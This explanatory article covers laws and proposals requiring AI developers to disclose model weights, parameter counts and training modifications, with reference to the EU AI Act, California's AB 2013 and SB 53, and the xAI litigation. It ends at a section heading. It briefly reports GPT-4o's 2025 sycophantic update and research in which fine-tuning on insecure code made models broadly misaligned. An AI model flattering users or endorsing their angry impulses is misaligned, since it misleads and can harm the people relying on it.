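# Requiring AI developers to disclose model weights, parameter counts and training modifications

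## What weights, parameters and training modifications are

Disclosure requirements for AI models are laws, contract terms or requests that oblige a developer to tell others what a model consists of. They usually cover the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training; its parameter count, which is how many weights it has; and its training modifications, which are any further training that changed the weights of an earlier version. Lawmakers, auditors and researchers ask for this material, and developers range from publishing nearly all of it to publishing almost none.

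### A model with three parameters

A lender could score loan applicants with a model small enough to write on one line:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Here x₁ is the applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, x₂ is the number of payments missed last year, and the lender approves the loan when the score y is above zero. The form of the equation (two inputs, each multiplied by a number, plus a constant) is the model's architecture. The model has three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b, and its weights are the values those parameters hold, say 1, −2 and 0. With these weights, an applicant who earns $50,000 and missed one payment scores 5 − 2 = 3 and gets the loan.

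Suppose a second lender uses the same equation with the values −1, 2 and 0. The same applicant scores −3, so this lender refuses the loan. The second model refuses everyone the first approves and approves everyone the first scores below zero. A filing that gave only the architecture and the parameter count would be identical for both models.

Training finds the parameters' values. Google's *Linear regression*, a module in the company's machine learning course, describes it as adjusting the numbers to shrink the gap between predicted and actual results. For example, if all three parameters start at zero, the model predicts 0 for a past applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The correct score was 3, so the model is off by 3. Gradient descent, the usual method, moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error, in proportion to the input that the parameter multiplies. With a step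 size of 0.05, w₁ rises to 0.6 and w₂ and b rise to 0.3 each, which brings the prediction closer to 3, at 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.8. The step also raises the weight on missed payments, which a lender would not want. Training repeats the step over many records, and other applicants' records push that weight back down.

The word "weight" has a narrow and a wide sense, and a drafter has to choose one. Google's course uses it only for the multipliers w₁ and w₂. It calls b the bias and uses "parameter" for both weights and biases, so by that usage the loan model has two weights and three parameters. In disclosure debates, "the weights" normally means the values of all the parameters, including biases. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on developers of the largest models, uses the wide sense. It defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training" and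 that helps turn inputs into outputs (text from the AGORA archive). The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, has nearly the same wording, taken from a 2023 executive order.

The list "1, −2, 0" is useless without the equation it belongs to. For this reason, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines an AI model in its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 as consisting of the architecture, the parameters, and the inference code (the software that runs the model).

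A language model works the same way at a much larger scale. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a score for each token that might come next. It computes these scores through many layers of sums like the lender's, followed by a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. Without such functions, the layers would be equivalent to one large linear equation. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a trained model as one specific configuration of billions of values. Some models use only part of these values to process each token. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token. The minus sign on w₂ in the lender's equation shows that missed payments count against an applicant, but nobody can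 read a language model's behavior from its billions of values in that way.

### How developers make a language model

Developers build these models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the stages often overlap and that different companies sometimes carry out different ones. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, has published an unusually full record of this process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the data, computing time and intermediate results for models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

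Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely, as in the lender example. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens this way. In a stage called midtraining, the team then used 100 billion tokens with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering. Another 100 billion tokens, which included long documents, trained the model to handle longer inputs. These stages took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 processors. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has little training in answering requests.

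The stages after that are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on prompts paired with good answers. The Olmo team then used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights to make the better answer in each of many pairs more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some scores come from checking a result, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, while others depend on judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the considerations include whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. All of post-training took about nine days for the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo model.

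Developers can train several models from one base model. Ettinger and colleagues turned theirs into Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly and briefly; and Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which skips the fine-tuning stages and starts with reinforcement learning. All three come in a 7-billion-parameter size, so at that size they cannot be distinguished by parameter count. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. This is a simple example of a training modification, because it changed the weights but kept the same architecture and number of parameters.

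A small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In 2025 researchers fine-tuned a model on code with security holes and found that it also became misaligned on subjects unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes that result and adds a comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters. The rate of broad misalignment was 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on bad data, and 0.0% when the experimenters blocked a particular pattern of internal activity throughout the fine-tuning. The lender's two opposite models were invented, but these two were real, and they behaved differently despite having the same size and the same starting model.

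Fine-tuning also doesn't always shift behaviour in the same direction. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 fine-tuned versions of one open model and 92 of another with the models they came from. In many categories of behaviour, the spread between versions was larger than the average shift, and the direction of the shift within a category could differ between the two families. The family average is therefore a poor predictor of the shift in a particular version, and the paper concludes that each version needs its own evaluation.

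Throughout training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which may come from the middle or the end of a stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the published sequence of checkpoints for a 7-billion-parameter model of the previous Olmo generation (base, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and final Instruct model) and gives a hash identifying the exact stored version of each. Researchers also use checkpoints from within a stage. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of pretraining to trace the order in which skills appear. NTIA lists pretrained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints and weights of fine-tuned models as separate types, and a developer could satisfy a request that asks only for "the weights" with any of them.

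### Changes that leave the weights alone

Users interact with a product built around the weights, and its developer can change how the product behaves without any training. The system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's own, with instructions on tone, role or forbidden subjects. Tools let the model search the web or run code. Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. The serving software, which runs the model on the company's machines, controls settings such as how randomly each token is chosen and how much of a long conversation the model receives.

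In April 2025, OpenAI changed both the weights and the system prompt of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, within one week. On Friday, April 25, it finished rolling out an update with new post-training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem while the new weights stayed in place. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A log of weight changes would include the Friday update and the Monday reversal but not Sunday's edit, and a log of model names would include none of them because the product was called "GPT-4o" throughout. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which is stored outside the weights, made the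 flattery worse in some cases.

Drafters have sometimes put all of this under one term. An earlier California bill defined "post-training modification" as modifying a model's capabilities "by any means", with fine-tuning as only one example, according to an Assembly committee analysis. Under that wording, a developer would have to consider tools as well as training runs. SB 53 is narrower in how it treats training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to an earlier model count towards the law's size threshold. A requirement that covers only training modifications will miss a new system prompt, but covering every change in capability will make the list of disclosures much longer.

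A few operations fall between the two groups. The Olmo team ran midtraining for its larger model twice in parallel and merged the results into a single set of weights. Companies commonly round weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. Merging and rounding both change the weights, but neither is a training step, so a drafter who wants them disclosed should name them.

### Levels of openness

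Developers differ in how much of this material they let outsiders see. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models by whether the developer publishes the weights, the training data and the "pipeline" (mainly the code for data preparation, training and evaluation). The examples below come from that classification, dated October 2026.

| Level | Weights | Training data | Training code | Example |
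|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | No | No | Anthropic's Claude models |
| Open weights | Yes | No | No | DeepSeek V4 |
| Open weights, data and training code | Yes | All or most | Yes | The Allen Institute's Olmo models |

Intermediate cases are rare. Zyphra's Zamba2 has open weights and data but a closed pipeline, while Spain's ALIA shares everything except the data. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model whose developer publishes data or code but withholds the weights. Even the most open models can have opaque parts, because developers often train on text generated by another company's closed model.

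Outsiders can at most send inputs to a closed model and read its outputs, which is called black-box access. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, inspect its internal computations and train it further, including to remove its safeguards.

The Open Source Initiative objects to the common practice of calling any downloadable model "open source". A familiar example is LLaMa, whose weights and inference code Meta released in February 2023, according to PBS. Under the Initiative's definition, a developer must also provide the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the result. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia and OLMo passed, but Llama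 2 and Mixtral were among those that did not, because of missing components, incompatible legal terms or both.

The definition's most disputed feature is that it does not always require developers to release the training data itself. The Initiative argues that medical records and much other material may be lawful to train on but unlawful to pass on, so requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Where data cannot be shared, it asks for a detailed description instead. Zingg and colleagues find this too loose and reserve "open data" for models whose developers publish all or a large part of the training data, or identify it precisely enough for others to largely reconstruct it. Their standard is more useful to someone who wants to search the data for a particular document, which a description does not allow. The Open Source Initiative's comparison of open weights with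 open-source AI also lists intermediate checkpoints only as "nice to have", so a model can qualify as open source even if its developer keeps every earlier version private.

Anyone who drafts, responds to or checks a disclosure requirement has to know which of three questions it is meant to help answer. The first is what the model is, including its architecture, parameter count, weights and the training steps that produced those weights. The second is why the model gives a certain answer or responds as it does to a certain kind of request. The third is whether the model is safe in a particular use, with particular instructions, tools and users.

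## Deciding what a disclosure is for and who receives it

A drafter should first settle what the recipient will do with the material, because that determines how much of it the recipient needs. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through this for training data. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used any personal information needs only a short description of the dataset. Someone who wants to know whether their own name is in it needs a way to query the dataset and get a yes or no. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent a population needs a large random sample or the whole set. All three might ask for "data transparency", but the short description would be useless to the auditor.

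The table below does the same for weights, parameter counts and training modifications. A downstream provider is a company that builds a product on another company's model.

| Purpose | Least disclosure that serves it | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a downstream provider integrate the model | A fixed name for each version, and advance notice of changes to the weights or system prompt. The parameter count and weights only if the provider runs the model itself | Downstream provider |
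| Showing a regulator which rules apply | The quantity that the rule's threshold uses, often training compute, with later training included | Regulator |
| Enabling outside research | Weights, architecture and inference code for work on a model's internals. Checkpoints and training records as well for work on how training changes a model | Researchers or the public |
| Holding a developer to its claims | The claim in a form that someone can check, an identifier for the exact version it describes, and enough access to repeat the measurement | The public for the claim, an auditor or regulator for the access |
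| Judging danger | Test results for the version in use, with its tools and safeguards; a record of changes since the tests; access for outside testers | Regulator or auditor |

The first row requires very little disclosure. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, a company with a product built on that model would have needed a warning and a way to stay on the old version. The weights would have been little use to it. Researchers need much more. Those who blocked a pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning needed the weights, and those who traced the order in which skills appear in pretraining also needed intermediate checkpoints.

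The parameter count plays a small part in the table. A provider can use it to estimate its hardware needs, and a regulator needs it if a rule sets a threshold by model size. It is nearly useless for judging danger, since models as different as the two lenders' can have the same count.

### Three gaps between disclosure and its goals

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in current rules on training data. They did not study model weights, parameter counts or training modifications, and the gaps take a different form for each of these.

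The specification gap is the mismatch between a rule's stated goal and what it requires developers to disclose. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including whether the datasets contain personal information. People can't learn from these summaries whether their own information is included. They would need query access to find out, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it. Shen and colleagues also point out that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can correct for skewed data by giving some examples more influence, or by changing the training algorithm, which none of the transparency requirements they examined covers. This is a good reason to require developers to disclose training modifications as well as data.

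A parameter count helps with hardly any goal beyond sizing hardware or applying a threshold. Weights contain far more information than most recipients need, in a form that few can use. The usefulness of a log of training modifications depends on how the developer words each entry. An entry that read "fine-tuned on code" would be true of both models in the insecure-code experiments, although they behaved very differently.

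The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what anyone does to enforce it. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as their example, since campaigners often propose "nutrition labels" for AI. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless abandoned random sampling, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

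AB 2013 has similar weaknesses. It assigns no agency to enforce it, so enforcement will probably fall to the state's attorney general under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff has to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure itself, which is hard for an author whose real complaint is that the developer copied a book. Full disclosure could also give that author evidence for a copyright suit, so a developer may decide it is cheaper to disclose too little. Shen and colleagues recommend naming one responsible agency, funding it properly and setting penalties in proportion to the violation.

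Part of this problem is easier for weights and parameter counts. An outsider with only black-box access can rarely confirm a statement about training data, partly because a model can memorise a text without readily reproducing it, but anyone who has the weights can count them. Disclosing a true parameter count is also less risky for a developer than disclosing a true list of data sources, because a count gives no one grounds for a copyright claim. Training modifications are harder to check. An inspector who compares two sets of weights can see that they differ but cannot tell which data the developer used or why. An entry about a modification may also embarrass the developer, for example by showing that it released an update despite a bad test result, so drafters should expect developers to word these entries vaguely.

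The impact gap arises when disclosure does not change what developers do, and Shen and colleagues give several reasons for it. Recipients may not understand the material. American home buyers face 50 different disclosure forms for federal home loans, which have not stopped predatory lending. Recipients may also have no alternative, because most developers pretrain on as much of the internet as they can. And companies may respond in ways nobody intended. After a US law required allergen labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting.

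Earlier researchers found the same problem in other fields. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), which Shen and colleagues cite, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil analysed 18 transparency policies and found that poor information and loopholes often made them ineffective or even counterproductive. They argue that a policy works when the information changes people's choices and those choices push the disclosing company to act as the policy intended. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic, arguing that most people neither understand mandated disclosures nor find them useful. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the ideal of transparency itself, because outsiders can see a system's parts and still be unable to hold anyone accountable for it.

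Notices to downstream providers about training modifications look promising by Fung, Graham and Weil's test. A provider understands the notice, can rerun its own tests and can often change supplier, so a developer that breaks its customers' products risks losing them. Buyers can also choose between open-weight and closed models. The sesame problem could still return if the law punishes omissions but tolerates vagueness. Developers may then report every change, however small, as an "update to improve quality", and providers will stop reading the notices.

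### Choosing the recipient

Publication reaches the most people who could use the material, but also every competitor. Few members of the public can do anything with a file of weights or a list of training runs. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for others. A developer cannot take weights back after publishing them. Publishing a parameter count or a log of training modifications reveals much less, although a competitor may infer something about the developer's costs and methods from either.

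A downstream provider can act on a disclosure immediately by testing the new version, delaying the switch to it, or leaving the developer. The developer can require confidentiality by contract, but a provider may buy from several developers and compete with one of them, so detailed training records could still reach a rival. Version names and change notices are rarely that sensitive.

Regulators can demand missing material, compare developers and punish false statements, but many lack the staff to do so. According to Shen and colleagues, government agencies have few if any AI experts. An office that received model weights might have nobody able to run them. Material can also leak from a regulator through poor security or public-records requests. A statute can reduce the risk from public-records requests by letting developers mark information as confidential and naming the official who decides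 whether the marking is justified.

An auditor can examine weights and training records on the developer's premises and publish only a conclusion. This exposes the material to the fewest people, but everyone else has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, which is difficult if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

A single requirement can set different disclosures for each of these recipients. For example, it could have developers publish the parameter count and a list of versions, notify downstream providers of each change, report training compute to a regulator, and give only an auditor access to the weights.

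### Trade secrets and the cost to small developers

In December 2025 xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him enforcing AB 2013 against it. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. If xAI published its sources, competitors would acquire the ones they lacked. Publication would also end xAI's property right in the secrets, so the company claimed that California was taking its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. xAI also complained that the law covers models released since January 2022, long before developers knew of any such duty, and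 that it gives them no way to mark information as confidential.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But he found xAI's account abstract, because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserve protection. Mondaq also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries. xAI had published a limited disclosure that it said revealed no secrets, and its remaining fear was that California would find that disclosure insufficient.

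The ruling gives weaker support to a law requiring developers to publish weights, which AB 2013 does not require. xAI lost on this point because its claim was vague. A developer with closed weights would probably have a much stronger claim, because it could identify the exact file, show what it cost to produce and describe how it is protected. Disclosing a parameter count is more like disclosing the size of a dataset. xAI argued that even size is valuable to competitors, but a developer loses much less by disclosing a single number than by disclosing a recipe or a working copy of the model.

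A drafter can answer much of this objection by limiting who receives the disclosure. xAI itself pointed out that courts in other cases have issued protective orders that keep AI training data confidential during litigation. Oregon's drug-pricing law, which has manufacturers report to a state department, survived a takings challenge in *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, including California. xAI contrasted AB 2013 with laws under which officials decide case by case whether the public needs a particular disclosure.

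The objection about cost comes mainly from investors in startups. In *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, Perault argues that disclosure laws burden small companies most. Penalties for errors make every filing expensive to check, and a startup may employ no lawyers, while a large platform may employ thousands. If states adopt different rules, the startup has to satisfy each of them. Perault concludes that such laws will make the market more concentrated, though he gives no figures for the cost.

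The strength of this argument depends on what the rule demands and from whom. A developer already knows its model's parameter count and should have a record of its own training runs, so reporting them should take little work. Reconstructing the history of every dataset since 2022 is much harder, a complaint xAI made about its older models. A size threshold like the one in SB 53 exempts most startups. AB 2013 applies much more widely because it defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" an AI system, so it may cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

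### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts are most lenient towards commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. For other commercial speech, they usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a disclosure directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Outside commercial speech, they apply strict scrutiny, a much harder test to meet, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

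xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It argued that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech and favours some viewpoints by exempting models for security, aircraft and national defence. It added that consumers care how a model performs and have little use for technical details about data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts from Judge Bernal's reply. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. A consumer might, for instance, want to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. He left open whether later evidence would show that high-level summaries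 are of little use to consumers.

California had lost two earlier cases in the Ninth Circuit. According to Perault, the court in *NetChoice v. Bonta* rejected a duty to write assessments of online services' risks to children, because companies would have to give opinions on a subjective question. The court also held that the First Amendment applies even when only the government receives the disclosure, so confidential filing can ease worries about trade secrets but does not remove this objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies. It considered those reports statements of opinion on politically contested subjects.

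The Ninth Circuit drew a clearer line on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to California's climate disclosure laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. They found that the state probably could not require figures on emissions by suppliers and customers, which companies would have to collect from others or estimate. They reached the same conclusion about reports on future climate risk, which involve predictions and value judgements. The National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) adds that the panel was divided and that the losing side could still ask for a rehearing.

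A parameter count, a list of versions and a factual record of training runs look like a company's own emissions. A duty to predict what harm a model might do looks more like the climate-risk report. If a law requires a company that fine-tunes a model to describe how someone else pretrained it, that company faces the same difficulty as one reporting its suppliers' emissions. No court has yet applied *Sanchez* to AI models in this way. A drafter who wants both facts and predictions can reduce the risk of losing both by putting them in separate provisions that can stand alone. In *Sanchez*, the trial court now has to decide whether the part on suppliers and customers can be severed. If it cannot, California may lose the valid part too.

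Under these cases, a disclosure law is also easier to defend if its drafter states a purpose and collects evidence for it. The judges in *Sanchez* considered each of California's aims separately. They accepted better information for investors as a reason for the direct-emissions reports but rejected the prevention of misleading advertising, because the state had not shown that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead anyone. AB 2013 has no statement of purpose, so xAI could argue from legislative history that the state's real aim was to influence models' outputs.

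Precise wording also helps. xAI objected that a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages, and Judge Bernal replied that the statute follows the phrase with a specific list of topics. He did not settle whether the law covers only "training" data or all data used in "development", because the statute uses both words. A rule on training modifications could create the same ambiguity if it also used the word "updates" without saying whether the two terms mean the same thing.

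xAI appealed. California defended the law in July 2026 as serving an important interest in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A three-judge panel heard the case on November 18. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so AB 2013 remains in force. Even a win for California at this stage would mean only that the law stays in effect while the lawsuit continues.

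### A short label or fuller disclosure

Perault proposes a short fact sheet called AI Model Facts as an alternative to the broader laws. It could list the model's training cutoff date, release date, supported languages and results on well-established benchmarks, along with the company's headquarters location and links to the terms of service. The developer of a base model would publish the sheet with each new model and correct it when it learned of a material change. Someone choosing a chatbot could read the sheet in a minute. It would probably survive a First Amendment challenge because its contents are factual and cheap to produce.

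The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, wants the public to know much more about how generative AI systems are built. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in support of California. The brief argues that large technology companies control what outsiders know about how they build their systems and how those systems affect public debate. In *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, the institute asks courts to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. This argument supports allowing such laws but doesn't settle which facts they should require. To decide that, a drafter still has to start from a purpose.

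Perault's label suits one purpose, helping users choose a product, and does not list weights, parameter counts or training modifications. It would not let a regulator apply a compute threshold or a researcher study a model's internals. Most of its value to a downstream provider would depend on whether developers treated a change in training as "material" and reported it promptly.

The proposal is weakest where it exempts companies that fine-tune someone else's base model. Perault argues that these companies cannot vouch for how the original developer trained the model, and that any duty on them should cover only facts they know. That is fair for pretraining, and it fits the distinction the court drew in *Sanchez*. But a company that fine-tunes a model knows better than anyone how it changed the weights. A rule limited to what companies know can therefore still require each one to disclose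 the training modifications it made.

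## What the law requires and what developers disclose today

The European Union requires developers to record a model's size and the main steps of its training, but most of that record goes only to officials who ask for it. California, New York and Illinois require the developers of the largest models to publish safety documents, but California's and New York's documents don't have to give a parameter count or describe any training run. The EU's main transparency article, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and China's rules on generative AI do not require developers to publish weights.

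| Law | Weights | Parameter count | Training and later changes | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | No duty to publish, but publishing them under an open licence can earn an exemption | For the AI Office on request, and for downstream providers | Description of the training process for authorities on request | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | No duty to publish. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights | Not required | A new public report for each substantially modified model, which need not describe the change | Since January 2026 |
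| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Not required | As in California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Cybersecurity is part of the required safety framework | Absent from the official summary | A new public report for each substantially modified model | From January 2027 |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | No duty to publish | Not named | Explanation of training data and algorithms to inspectors | Since August 2023 |

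### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has rules on general-purpose models that apply to "providers", meaning companies that develop such a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. As a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, so the rules also cover models much less advanced than the leading ones. SB 53's threshold is a thousand times higher.

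The European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces the central provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provision gives providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation and supply it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must give a second set of documents to downstream providers. They must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and they must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The summary is the only one of these that requires providers to tell the public anything about how they made the model, and it covers only data.

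Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documents. Annex XI covers the file for the authorities, which according to the FAQ includes the model's architecture, training process and data, and the computing resources and energy used. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers the file for downstream providers and lists "the architecture and number of parameters", along with items including the licence, the intended tasks, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and provenance of the training data. It has no entry for training methods. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model can therefore cite the annex when asking how large the model is, but to find out whether the latest round of reinforcement learning rewarded answers that users liked, it has to rely on Article 53's more general requirement of "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations"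 of the model.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If technology changes, the Commission can also amend both annexes without a new act of parliament, so it could add an entry on training modifications to Annex XII.

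The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes another company's model as a provider only if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much compute as the original training, so few fine-tuners will have to document anything under these rules. Those that do will have to document only their own changes and the new training data, which addresses Perault's objection about pretraining.

### The Model Documentation Form

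The AI Act does not specify how much detail a provider has to give. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that gives more specific guidance, and providers may sign it or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it complies on transparency. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

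Signatories can record everything on the European Commission's standard *Model Documentation Form*, which has tick-boxes for who may see each item. The rows below are those that cover a model's identity, size and training.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | The number, to at least two significant figures | A size band | A size band |
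| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
| Earlier models it was built from | Names and versions | Same | Same |
| Training process | About 400 words | Same | Nothing |
| Reasons for the main training choices | About 200 words | Same | Nothing |
| Training compute | To at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Evidence of the model's identity | A hash of the files or the address of the service, where available | Same | Nothing |

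A signatory gives downstream providers the items ticked for them without waiting for a request, but it sends the AI Office only the items the office asks for. National authorities have to ask through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. Officials who receive the answers must keep trade secrets confidential. A company can therefore keep an exact parameter count on file for years without anyone outside the company reading it.

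The form's instructions on parameters are looser than the Act's wording. Annex XII requires that downstream providers get the "number of parameters", while the form gives them one of eight bands, from under 500 million to over a trillion. The drafters may have chosen bands to protect trade secrets, which Article 53 safeguards when it sets out what downstream providers receive. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. But AGORA's copy of the code, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), includes a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A downstream provider that needed the precise number could argue that a band does not satisfy the annex. It would be more practical to request the number under the code, which requires signatories to answer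 requests for further necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. It is doubtful that a provider that uses the model over the internet, without running it itself, could show that it needs the exact number.

The 400 words on training are enough to name the stages and methods. The form's sample answer explains in three sentences that a model started from random weights, learned to predict the next word over one pass through its data, and then went through post-training on human preferences. Someone could describe the main Olmo models this way in well under 400 words. But 400 words could not include what makes the Olmo record useful to researchers, such as the intermediate results after each stage or the data used in it.

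The form does ask what the developer designed the model to optimise for, a detail many shorter descriptions leave out. On a careful reading, OpenAI would have had to revise its answer when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training in April 2025, because the code has signatories update their documents for new versions of a model. They must also keep the old documents until ten years after the model went on the market, so an official could ask for both versions and compare them. OpenAI's business customers, who had the most immediate use for the information, would have had no right under the form to see either version.

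The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of this. That fits the Act's aims fairly well, because officials supervising the market and companies integrating models can work with confidential documents, but researchers and journalists gain little from this arrangement.

### The exemption for open models

Article 53 exempts a provider from both documentation duties if it releases its model openly. The licence must be free and open-source, and allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the architecture and on how to use the model. According to the FAQ, the provider must not charge for any of this, and a provider based outside the EU that meets these conditions need not appoint a representative there. All providers, open or not, still need a copyright policy and a public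 summary of their training content.

Of the laws compared here, the Act comes closest to requiring developers to publish weights, but it works as an incentive, since a developer may keep its weights private and complete the paperwork instead. Not every downloadable model qualifies, because a provider whose licence forbids certain uses or customers would have trouble meeting the Act's condition.

The exemption is justified for size and architecture, which open weights reveal, but not for training. The weights do not contain a description of the training process, and the Act does not require an exempt provider to publish one. A small company that releases an open model can therefore lawfully disclose less about its training stages than a closed competitor must document for the AI Office. Drafters who borrow this exemption for another law could fix this by requiring exempt providers to publish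 a short account of the training steps.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that it is among the most capable models or has a comparable impact. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that its model is less capable than expected for that much computation. If the Commission disagrees, the provider must provide the full documentation, even though anyone can already download the weights.

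Such a provider must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft matters before release but makes little sense once the weights are public. The main reason for withdrawing the exemption is that a regulator cannot learn from the weights alone what the developer tested or found.

### The American state laws

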